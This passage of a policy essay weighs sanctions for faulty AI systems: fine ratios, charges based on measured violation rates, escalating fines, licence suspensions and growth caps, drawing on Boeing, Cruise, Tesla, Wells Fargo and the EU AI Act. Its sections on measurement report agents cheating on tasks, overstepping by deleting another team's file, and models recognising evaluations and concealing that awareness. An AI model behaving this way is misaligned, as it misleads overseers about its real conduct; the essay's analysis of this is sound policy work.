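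Punitive damages face a tighter limit. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court threw out a $2 million award over an undisclosed repainting that had reduced a car's value by $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would be constitutional. At nine to one, the defendant pays ten times the harm in total, which is enough to deter violations if at least one in ten is punished. If victims catch only one in a hundred, as they might with a secretly biased hiring program, deterrence requires a total of a hundred times the harm, ten times what the limit allows.

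The court said in *Gore* that a higher ratio may be justified when an injury is hard to detect, and lower courts have allowed higher ratios on that basis. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), two guests bitten by bedbugs at a Chicago motel each won $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Richard Posner upheld the awards partly because the motel could otherwise profit from victims who never sued. He noted that each guest's total came to $1,000 for each of the motel's 191 rooms, so the jury seems to have chosen the room as its unit of violation.

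*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle for policy-level violations. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, although it may consider that harm when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The first victim of a faulty AI system can therefore tell the jury about the thousands of others but can't collect punitive damages for the harm done to them. Making the developer pay for the whole pattern requires a class action or a public fine.

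### Charging for the measured rate

Regulators could stop counting violations altogether. They could test each version of a system, measure how often it breaks the rule, and multiply that rate by how much people use it:

charge = violation rate × number of uses × harm per violation.

American fuel-economy law has long based its fines on the number of cars. Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR, a carmaker owes $17 for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which its average falls short of the standard, multiplied by the number of cars, minus credits. A carmaker that missed by one mile per gallon on a million cars would owe $170 million, and every further car would add $170. Congress cut the rate for passenger cars and light trucks to zero in July 2025, so the formula is now useful mainly as a model.

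For AI agents, the closest thing to such a measurement is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

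Most cheating of this kind is not illegal, so a regulator would need tests for actual breaches, such as unauthorized access. The cheating rates can still illustrate how the charge would work. If each violation did $2 of harm, a million tasks would cost OpenAI $16,000 and Google $1.26 million at their models' rates. Each additional task would add 1.6 cents to OpenAI's bill and $1.26 to Google's. Because there is no cap, every further violation adds to the charge, and a repair that halves the rate halves the bill. The regulator also doesn't have to catch individual violations, so it needs no multiplier to make up for those it misses.

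The rate is the weak point, because an average across scenarios measures violations in use only if the scenarios resemble what people ask for, in the right proportions. Suppose 99% of real tasks are coding and 1% are storage clean-ups. Model A breaks the rules in 2% of coding tasks and 60% of clean-ups, and model B in 10% of both. A test that weights both kinds of task equally gives A a rate of 31% and B a rate of 10%. In real use, A's rate is 2.6% and B's is still 10%, so A's developer would be charged more even though A breaks the rules less often.

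The number of violations found also depends on the test and on how hard somebody looks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of passes by 22 models on a set of hacking tasks. Earlier audits of similar tasks found it in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The three figures have different denominators, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The strictest warning against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, so a developer's fines could fall by about three quarters if the regulator included such a warning in the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor may miss some instances.

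A model may also behave better because it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increases covert harmful behaviour. If an agent breaks the rules in 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test, a suspicion rate of 96% would lower the measured rate to 0.4%, and the developer would pay for only one violation in 25.

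The distortion could be much smaller than that, because it depends on the difference between how often a model suspects a test during tests and how often it does so in real tasks. If the same agent also suspected a test in 90% of its real tasks, it would break the rules in only 1% of them, and the developer would pay for two of every five violations. Correcting for the difference requires knowing both rates, which models don't reliably reveal. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A charge on test results would make the problem worse, because a developer would save money whenever training taught a model to recognize tests, even unintentionally.

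Measuring the rate in real use would be safer. An independent auditor could draw a random sample of completed tasks from the developer's logs and check them for violations. To measure a rate of 0.8% to within 0.2 percentage points, the auditor would need about 7,600 tasks, which is affordable for any large developer. The auditor would have to protect users' privacy and would still miss violations that leave no trace in the logs. User reports can't replace the sample because they don't show how many tasks went well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents, but they yield no rate for this reason. The complaints suggest that the harm per violation also needs measuring, since an automated classifier rated 41% of the incidents negligible and 3.4% severe. For models that anyone can download and run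 on private computers, the developer has neither the logs nor a count of uses, so this charge would have to fall on the companies that run them.

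## Fines that rise when the violation is repeated

Under a flat fine, a developer pays the same for its thousandth violation as for its first. This works if the fine is large enough that every worthwhile repair costs the developer less than continuing to pay. But many flat fines are too low for that, whether because of a cap or because legislators had human offenders in mind. The developer can then keep paying instead of fixing the fault. If the fine rises with each violation, paying eventually costs more than fixing the fault, even when the first fine is small.

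### A small fine that made parents later

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for pickups at least ten minutes late. Late pickups at those six averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine, 16 while it applied, and nearly 19 in the four weeks after the centres withdrew it. At the four centres without a fine, the average fell from 10 to about 8.

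Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they came late too often. The centre might have excluded their child. The fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Another common explanation is that paying relieved the parents of guilt, which probably matters less for companies. But companies can also come to see a fine as the worst they can expect. If the authorities publish a modest fine, accept payment and do nothing else, managers can stop worrying about a ban and budget for the fine.

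Later tests of this result have been mixed. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, replicated it at ten centres with the same fine, and the families who were already late most often increased their lateness most. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, tested the idea with a survey. Respondents behaved better when fined and went back to their old behaviour when the fines ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' observed behaviour, but the second day-care study had the same team and the same small fine as the original, so neither study shows how general the effect is.

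A French town had more success with a tougher schedule of fines. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 leisure centres in 2013. A family paid nothing for its first delay of up to 15 minutes in a school year, but a second delay meant paying for both. The fine was €1 to €10 per quarter-hour, depending on income, and the town warned that it could exclude the children of parents who kept coming late. Late pickups fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month to 96, and the town never had to exclude anyone.

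The 2012 figure is an extrapolation from the 11 centres that had kept usable records. At those centres, late pickups fell by 42% between the first five months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, which makes the estimate more believable. But there was no control group, and the town had also consulted parents and appealed to them to respect the staff's time, so the threat of exclusion may explain much of the fall or very little of it.

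### Two periods, three schedules

An appendix to *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses a two-period model to show why a rising schedule of fines can deter as well as a flat one while collecting less money. In a version with invented numbers, a regulator discovers a fault in period 1. The developer can spend $100,000 on a repair attempt that works 80% of the time. If it doesn't attempt the repair, or the repair fails, the violation continues in period 2.

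A repair lowers the chance of a period-2 fine from 100% to 20%, so it is worth attempting if 80% of that fine exceeds $100,000. The fine must therefore be just over $125,000. The regulator can also fine only developers that made no attempt, and then just over $100,000 is enough:

| | Flat fine | Fine only in period 2 | Fine only if no repair was attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine in period 1 | $125,000 | $0 | $0 |
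| Fine in period 2 if the violation continues | $125,000 | $125,000 | $100,000, or $0 after an attempt |
| Expected fines without a repair | $250,000 | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected fines with a repair | $150,000 | $25,000 | $0 |

All three schedules give the developer just enough reason to attempt the repair. The period-1 fine adds nothing to that reason, because the developer can't undo the first violation. The incentive comes from the threat of the next fine, and a developer that responds to it pays a sixth as much under the second schedule as under the first.

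Collecting less matters because regulators have to investigate, negotiate and defend appeals to impose fines, and large fines attract political pressure. But the table starts after the fault has appeared, so it leaves out the developer's decision about how thoroughly to test before release. The period-1 fine affects that decision, and if the first violation is free, the developer will test too little. For AI systems, it is better to charge for the harm from the first violation onward and add the higher steps on top. This gives up some of the saving in enforcement costs but leads to better testing.

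### What escalation does to air pollution

The EPA and its state counterparts have long used escalating penalties for industrial air pollution. A plant that breaks the rules becomes a "regular violator". If its violations are serious or repeated, regulators can designate it a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines. The plant keeps that status until it has resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

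In 2011 a Texas oil refinery received the designation after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a leak. The next year it had a small release much like earlier ones, but this time regulators doubled the fine. The designation ended in 2013, after the refinery made two investments in pollution control.

Blundell and colleagues estimate that without this escalation, pollution damages would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519% to keep damages the same. A 2019 draft of their paper, which gives these figures as 167% and 533%, uses data on 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. The average fine was about $600 a quarter for a regular violator and $8,000 for a high priority violator. High priority violators therefore paid about thirteen times as much, although their pollution damages were only about twice as high.

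The estimate has three steps. The first is a statistical description of the regulators: given a plant's status, history, region and industry, how likely are an inspection, a fine and a change of status? The second assumes that plants know these odds and invest in pollution control when

cost of investing < expected enforcement costs without it − expected enforcement costs with it,

where enforcement costs include future fines, inspections and the burden of the status itself. The computer then looks for the costs that best reproduce when plants actually invested. Plants may differ, so the method starts with a large grid of possible cost profiles and estimates what share of plants fits each. For about 96% of plants, an investment turned out to be as costly as $218,000 to $450,000 in fines.

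The third step replaces the rising fines with a uniform fine for all violators and calculates what the same plants would do. In the draft, this raises the share of plants in high priority status from 1.3% to 30%. Plants with low costs would still invest under a moderate fine, but those with high costs would delay investing and would not face a higher fine for delaying.

This kind of estimate, which economists call structural, can compare the existing system with one that no regulator has tried, but it can't show that plants would behave that way, since nobody has observed them without escalation. The result also depends on the model. If it assumes that all plants have the same costs, removing escalation raises damages by only about 21% in the draft. The version with different costs fits the data better, because it more closely reproduces how often the same plant invests again, but its estimate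 is also imprecise. The standard error is about $1 million, so damages of $4 million per plant per quarter could plausibly be anywhere from $2 million to $6 million.

The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The simulation removes the burden of the status itself, such as bad publicity, as well as the higher fines, so the 164% is not the effect of higher fines alone. It also leaves inspection policy unchanged, although a regulator that gave up escalation might well inspect differently.

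Making the schedule steeper seems to add little. In the draft, doubling the fines for high priority violators would cut damages by less than 3%. Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, find that US water regulators already concentrate too much on frequent violators. Threatening a plant that rarely breaks the rules costs the regulator little, because the regulator rarely has to carry out the threat. If imposing a fine costs the regulator 10 cents per dollar, threatening a plant with $10,000 per violation costs $1,000 a year if the plant commits one violation a year and $20,000 if it commits 20. They estimate that an additional sanction prevents ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at infrequent violators instead of frequent ones.

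The two findings are compatible, since escalating penalties can be worth having even if the highest one is already too high. The second finding is also less of a concern for AI. A faulty fleet violates very often, but one proceeding can cover thousands of violations from the same fault, so carrying out the threatened penalty need not cost thousands of times as much as it would for a single violation.

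### Fines that the neighbours notice

A threat of higher fines has to be believable to deter violations, and companies judge this partly by whether regulators fine other companies. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill for water pollution, the violation rate among all mills in that state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

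These findings rest on only 24 fines in nine years, and a state that starts issuing fines may also be getting tougher in other ways that mills notice. The mills reported their own emissions, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they reported differently when an inspector was present. If the effect carries over to AI, fining the first developer to reach the second step of a schedule will deter the others more than any number of warning letters. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each could dismiss another's fine as a special case.

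Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, found that paper mills owned by larger firms were less sensitive to inspections but more sensitive to other enforcement actions. This suggests that fines may influence large companies, provided that the authorities are willing to impose them on a company the size of Boeing.

### Boeing and the banks

For large American companies, the next step is often a prosecution. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them, and can revive them if the company breaks the agreement. Boeing signed one in January 2021 over a charge that it had conspired to defraud the United States by deceiving the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. A false reading from one sensor could make the software push the aircraft's nose down, and this happened before two crashes that killed 346 people.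 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, which included a criminal fine of $243.6 million but was mostly compensation for airlines and the victims' families.

In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a proper programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disputed this, but in July it agreed to plead guilty and pay a second $243.6 million fine. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department dropped the guilty plea and offered a non-prosecution agreement, which kept the second fine and also required Boeing to pay $444.5 million for the families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He did not think the agreement secured enough accountability, but concluded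 that he could not force the government to prosecute.

Boeing therefore paid the same fine for breaking the agreement as for the original offence. The amount was less than a day and a half of its 2024 revenue. Prosecutors had little room to go higher, because the two fines together reached the legal maximum of twice what Boeing had saved on pilot training. They could have insisted on a conviction, but that might have endangered Boeing's government contracts, and Boeing builds much of the country's military aircraft. If prosecutors carry out a threat of a $10 billion loss one time in 50, the expected cost to the company is $200 million. A $500 million fine imposed half the time is a stronger deterrent, because its expected cost is $250 million.

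The bank UBS paid a $400 million penalty under a 2012 non-prosecution agreement over the rigging of benchmark interest rates. In 2015 the Justice Department cancelled the agreement because of misconduct in currency trading, and UBS pleaded guilty to the interest-rate fraud and paid another $203 million, about half the first penalty. The conviction was an escalation, but the securities regulator waived several of the business restrictions that would normally have followed.

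UBS was unusual mainly because its agreement was cancelled. In 2011 The New York Times counted at least 51 cases over 15 years in which Wall Street firms had broken anti-fraud laws after promising the regulator not to do so again. In 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that 10% to 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before.

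These numbers don't prove that the earlier penalties failed, because nobody knows how many violations the same firms would have committed without them. A bank with 200,000 employees will probably commit a second offence within a decade, and that offence may be unrelated to the first. Legislators can define repetition much more narrowly for software, because the same fault produces the same violation.

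### What counts as a repetition

The simplest rule would raise the fine with every incident. It works for a person, who usually has time to reconsider between offences, but a fleet of self-driving cars can commit 20 violations in an afternoon, before anyone at the company has heard of the first. If the fine started at $300 and doubled each time, the twentieth violation would cost $157 million. A fleet of 3,000 cars would reach its twentieth violation about 100 times as fast as a fleet of 30 with the same fault. The fine would depend mostly on the size of the company's fleet and hardly at all on how the company responded.

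A second rule would count only incidents that occur after the developer has notice of the fault. This makes more sense, because the developer can then repair the system or keep it out of the situation in which it fails. Since all copies share one policy, notice about one copy should count for all of them. If a hospital tells a developer that its billing agent overcharges patients, the same overcharge at another hospital a month later is a repetition by the developer, even though it is the first at that hospital.

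A letter from a school district or an alert from the company's own monitoring should count as notice, because the developer learns as much from either as it would from a regulator. But if only actual knowledge counts, the developer benefits from not reading its logs. The law could therefore treat a developer as having notice once a reasonable search would have found the fault. It could also let the developer pay the lower, ordinary fine for violations that it finds and reports itself.

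A third option is to count only incidents that happen after the developer says it has repaired the fault. Such an incident shows that the developer's tests missed something, but counting only these incidents rewards a developer for never announcing a repair. Boeing, for example, was still working on a software change when a second 737 MAX crashed, a little over four months after the first. Under this rule the second crash would not have counted as a repetition, although Boeing knew by then what the software could do.

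Attempted repairs also often fail. In the air-pollution data, 25% of the high priority violators that invested in one quarter still had that status at the end of the next. Excusing any company that attempts a repair, as the third schedule in the two-period example does, encourages cheap attempts. Suppose a quick patch costs $20,000 and works 30% of the time, a thorough repair costs $100,000 and works 90% of the time, and a fault that survives does $500,000 of harm. A developer that owes nothing after an attempt will choose the patch. If it owes the $500,000 whenever the fault survives, the thorough repair costs it less on average, at $150,000 compared with $370,000 for the patch.

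Notice is the best of the three triggers, and it should be followed by a short repair period during which the ordinary fine applies. Once that period ends, the higher fine should apply whether or not the developer has announced a repair. This is not too harsh on developers that try honestly to fix the system and fail, because a developer that is unsure of its repair can limit the system's use until it is sure.

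The law must also define when two violations count as the same. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company's November 2025 correction, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the original fault remained or a different one had the same effect. Courts should compare the rule broken and the situation (passing a stopped school bus) rather than the code responsible. Otherwise, a developer could call every recurrence a new fault. If the cause is new and the developer could not reasonably have found it earlier, the developer should be able to prove this with its logs and pay the ordinary fine.

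The higher fine should end only when the developer has evidence that the repair works, not just a month without complaints. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that the cars now pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 recorded encounters without a violation. A fleet that meets 500 stopped buses a day could record that many in six school days. A fleet that meets ten a day would need most of two school years, so small developers should also be allowed to use simulated encounters.

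## Suspending the licence or capping growth

A fine lets a faulty system keep running while its developer works on the repair. A regulator that can suspend the licence can stop the system until the repair works. The harm ends on the day of the order. The company then loses profit for each day the suspension lasts, so the regulator does not have to put a price on each violation.

### What a day of suspension costs

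Let *m* be the profit a company loses on each day of a suspension, meaning its revenue minus the costs that stop along with the service. Let *g* be the future profit it loses each day because customers leave for rivals and don't come back. If the regulator accepts the repair after *T* days, the suspension costs the company

*T* × (*m* + *g*).

The harm avoided each day is *v* × *h*, where *v* is the number of violations the system would have committed that day and *h* is the average harm from each. The company's daily cost exceeds the harm avoided when

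*m* + *g* > *v* × *h*.

In the earlier example, a fleet of 2,000 cars illegally passes 10,000 stopped school buses in 100 school days. That is 100 violations a day, each with an expected harm of $50, for a total of $5,000 a day. If each car earns $50 a day above its running costs, suspending the fleet costs the company at least $100,000 a day, or 20 times the expected harm.

A suspension that costs the company $100,000 a day will make it hurry. Suppose its engineers can finish a repair in 10 days for $1 million or in 30 days for $200,000. If the cars keep running and the company pays $50 for every pass, the quick repair costs $1.05 million in total and the slow one $350,000, so the company chooses the slow one. If the cars are off the road, the quick repair costs $2 million in total and the slow one $3.2 million, so it chooses the quick one.

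But the extra $800,000 for a faster repair is worth spending only because the cars are off the road. Unless rivals can carry the passengers just as well, society gives up a service worth $100,000 a day or more to avoid $5,000 of harm. It would do better to let the cars run and wait for the slow repair. A suspension makes more sense when the daily harm probably exceeds the value of the service, or when outsiders can't tell whether it does because the company has hidden what its system does. The regulator therefore still has to judge whether the harm exceeds the service's value, but it doesn't need the exact figure that a fine requires.

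The length of the suspension also depends on the regulator. If an agency takes 60 days to review any repair, a company that finishes its repair in 10 days is suspended for 70. A fleet that is off the road can't collect the 3,000 or so recorded bus encounters needed to show that its repair works, so the regulator has to allow it some way to test the repair.

### Cruise: $2.1 million in fines and a lost permit

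Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company and Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Other Cruise cars with the same software would probably have done the same. About a month later, the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, Newsday reported.

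California had already tried a milder measure in August, when it halved the 300 driverless cars that Cruise could run in San Francisco after one of them hit a fire truck (NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023)). On 24 October the state's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). The suspension had no end date, but Cruise could still test repairs on real streets with a safety driver at the wheel. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide.

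The misrepresentation concerned the dragging. On a video call with NHTSA the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described the accident but didn't mention the dragging, and the part of the video that showed it did not play because of technical problems. Cruise sent the agency the full video that day, but its written reports left out the dragging until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

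Cruise's fines were small. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, fined the company the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld information, or $112,500 (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to the commission's ruling. NHTSA's penalty was $1.5 million. Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with submitting a false report and settled for a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The injured woman received an $8 million settlement, far more than the three penalties combined (SFist, 2024).

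In December 2024 GM stopped funding robotaxi development. GM (2024) expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year, so the three fines together were less than one day's savings.

GM attributed its exit from Cruise's robotaxi business to the time and money needed to expand, and to growing competition. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016 (Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business*, 2024). The suspension could still have had a large effect, since Cruise ran no driverless service in California for more than a year while Waymo kept driving. Cruise was losing money, so a day without passengers cost it little or no current profit. Nearly all the damage was to *g*, its future business, and how much that mattered depended on GM's patience. A more patient owner might have kept Cruise going under the same order, so a regulator can't set the size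 of such a penalty precisely.

NHTSA's order also imposed reporting requirements that were more useful than its penalty. Every 90 days Cruise had to report its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations, including those that weren't ticketed. It also had to report the safety benchmarks at which it would shrink its operations. A regulator with that information could restrict a fleet earlier and more narrowly than California did.

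### Tesla: a 30-day threat over a name

California's case against Tesla concerned its marketing, which from May 2021 used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for driver-assistance features that need constant human supervision. In November 2025 an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each.

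The DMV accepted the finding on 16 December but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so Tesla could go on building cars, and gave the company 60 days to address its use of the term "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days (California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The DMV's director told reporters that he wanted to give Tesla "one more chance". Tesla replied that no customer had complained, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

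On 17 February 2026 the state announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences (California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already added "Supervised" to "Full Self-Driving" during the case, and sales never stopped.

The threat worked because dropping a name cost Tesla far less than a month without sales in its biggest US market would have. Even so, Tesla ran the marketing for more than four years before the threat became real, and then took about two months to change it. The case is poor evidence about software faults, because Tesla knew how to fix an advertisement, whereas a developer under the same deadline might not know what was causing its system's violations.

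### Wells Fargo: seven years without growth

In 2016 the public learned that employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. KAZU reported that a high-pressure sales culture drove workers to dupe customers. Such pressure is about as close as a human organization comes to a shared policy, because it produces the same violation across many branches.

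On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The Fed had never before capped a firm's overall growth. The bank could keep taking deposits and making loans, but it had to improve its governance and risk management before it could expand (Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). Regulators also penalized some of the bank's executives personally.

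The cap cost Wells Fargo far more than the bank first expected. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018) reported that the bank predicted a loss of $300 million to $400 million of profit in 2018. Its executives hoped to meet the conditions by the end of that year. Estimates of the lost profit reached $4 billion by 2020 (Banking Dive) and about $36 billion by the cap's seventh anniversary (Levitt, *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*). The bank's 2020 settlement over the scandal was $3 billion (McGraw Hill, *After the Scandal*, 2025), about a twelfth of the later estimate.

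The $36 billion is a rough figure based on the assumption that, without the cap, Wells Fargo would have grown like its major rivals and kept its usual profit margins. A bank with its reputation might have grown more slowly anyway. The cap's effect also varied from year to year. After more than five years under the cap, chief executive Charlie Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" at that moment because demand for loans was weak (Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*).

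A little algebra explains why the early forecasts were so low. Suppose a robotaxi company would have added *a* cars a day, each earning *k* a day. After *T* days under a cap it is missing *aT* cars, and its total loss is about

½ × *a* × *k* × *T*².

If *a* is 10 and *k* is $50, the company loses $225,000 in the first 30 days and $8.1 million in 180 days, so a delay six times as long costs 36 times as much. By the same rule, Wells Fargo's loss of $4 billion after two and a half years would grow to $31 billion after seven, which is close to the published estimate. The match is partly luck, because the estimates compared the bank with different groups of rivals, and the pandemic and inflation enlarged other banks' balance sheets between the two dates.

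The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after an outside review and its own assessment, and kept the order's other provisions in place (Federal Reserve, 2025). The breadth of the conditions caused much of the delay. Wells Fargo had to check thousands of processes across a company of more than 200,000 employees, and the bank and the regulator took months to agree on what "adopt and implement" meant. A narrower sanction in 2016 had worked much faster. After Wells Fargo twice failed to produce an acceptable plan for winding itself up, the Federal Reserve banned it from certain acquisitions and from setting up new international units, and the bank submitted a successful plan within months.

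A condition for an AI developer could be narrower still, such as a violation rate below one in 1,000 in the situation where the fault appeared. A growth cap does not stop the existing fleet's violations. If 2,000 cars illegally pass 100 buses a day, they will keep doing so until someone repairs them. A cap suits a fault that is tolerable at the fleet's present size but would become serious at five times that size.

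The cap seems to have frightened other banks. Levitt reports that when Citigroup's chief executive was vague about whether her bank was under a secret cap, its shares fell 5% before she denied it. A size limit can also distort what a company does within it. Wells Fargo's assets became riskier in 2018, while those of other large banks did not (*Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*). Similarly, a robotaxi company with a capped fleet might drive each car for longer hours, so a cap on miles would be harder to get around.

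### Companies that people depend on

Regulators are reluctant to stop a service that many people use. California took a small, loss-making fleet off the road, but it let Tesla keep building and selling cars. The Federal Reserve left Wells Fargo's branches open.

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The EPA did not suspend BP from new federal contracts until November 2012, about two weeks after the company agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges. The agency cited a "lack of business integrity". BP, a major supplier of fuel to the US military, kept its existing contracts but could not win new drilling leases in the Gulf. The EPA ended the suspension in March 2014, when BP accepted five years of requirements on safety, ethics and governance,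 with an independent auditor to check them.

BP had sealed the well long before the suspension, so the suspension prevented no further harm from the spill, but it gave the government leverage over how BP was run. American AI developers generally need no licence to release a model, but a government that buys their services could use the same leverage without a new licensing law. This would work only on developers that want government business, and only if the government could do without their services for a while.

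A sanction can also hurt a company's customers, who did nothing wrong. In April 2020 the US government began lending to small businesses through the banks, and Wells Fargo calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of the loans before it reached its asset cap. More than 170,000 customers had expressed interest in the first two days, according to Dodd Frank Update. The Federal Reserve soon agreed not to count the loans toward the cap. The programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, by which time the bank had arranged only about $120 million. In ordinary times customers could take their business elsewhere, and many did. InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* cites a study which estimated that the cap lost the bank deposits equal to 2.2% of all American bank deposits.

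For robotaxis, the most serious objection is that a suspension can get people hurt. Recall the fleet whose crashes do $1 million of harm a year, where human drivers on the same trips would do $4 million. Its illegal bus passes add $500,000. Taking the cars off the road saves the $500,000 but adds $3 million in crashes, if all the passengers go back to human drivers. Narrower orders do better. Suppose that 15% of trips take place while school buses are running, and that a third of those trips use streets on bus routes:

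| Order | Trips lost | Bus-pass harm avoided | Extra crash harm | Change in yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the whole fleet | 100% | $500,000 | $3 million | +$2.5 million |
| Suspend during school-bus hours | 15% | $500,000 | $450,000 | −$50,000 |
| Suspend in those hours on bus routes | 5% | $500,000 | $150,000 | −$350,000 |

Waymo refused Austin's request for the middle kind of order. On these invented figures, that order would have been barely worthwhile, and keeping the cars off bus routes at those times would have been clearly better.

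Software makes narrow orders practical, since one instruction can keep every car out of the situation where the policy fails. Regulators can restrict where a system operates, as California did when it banned Waymo from freeways, or at what hours. They can also restrict what it does. If an AI agent keeps breaking into other companies' computers, its developer could cut off its internet access but still let users ask it questions. Narrow orders also make the threat more believable, because fewer people object to losing a small part of a service. The company loses less profit too. In the earlier example, if profits are spread evenly over trips, keeping its cars off bus routes would lose it $5,000 a day, which happens to equal the harm they were doing.

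### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data, a way to object to its use in training, and an age check. OpenAI could make these changes without retraining the model. A learned tendency to break into computers would probably take longer to remove, and the more businesses depended on the model, the more pressure regulators would face to lift the suspension.

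Article 93 of the EU's AI Act now gives the European Commission a similar power across the bloc. The Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce the model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any resulting commitments binding. California's regulator also gave Tesla a chance to avoid sanctions.

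The EU's powers to inspect AI models and block their access to the market took effect on 2 August 2026, and it can fine a developer just for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after a question about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred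 and what they had changed. Several civil-society groups called for full enforcement of the act, including fines and the removal of models from the market, in an open letter to the European Council of national leaders (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

A developer could also refuse to comply. Under the AI Act, the fine for refusing could not exceed €600 million for the company in the earlier example, which has a turnover of €20 billion. If withdrawing its model from Europe would cost the company €2 billion in profit, paying the fine would be cheaper, at least until the Commission found a further sanction.

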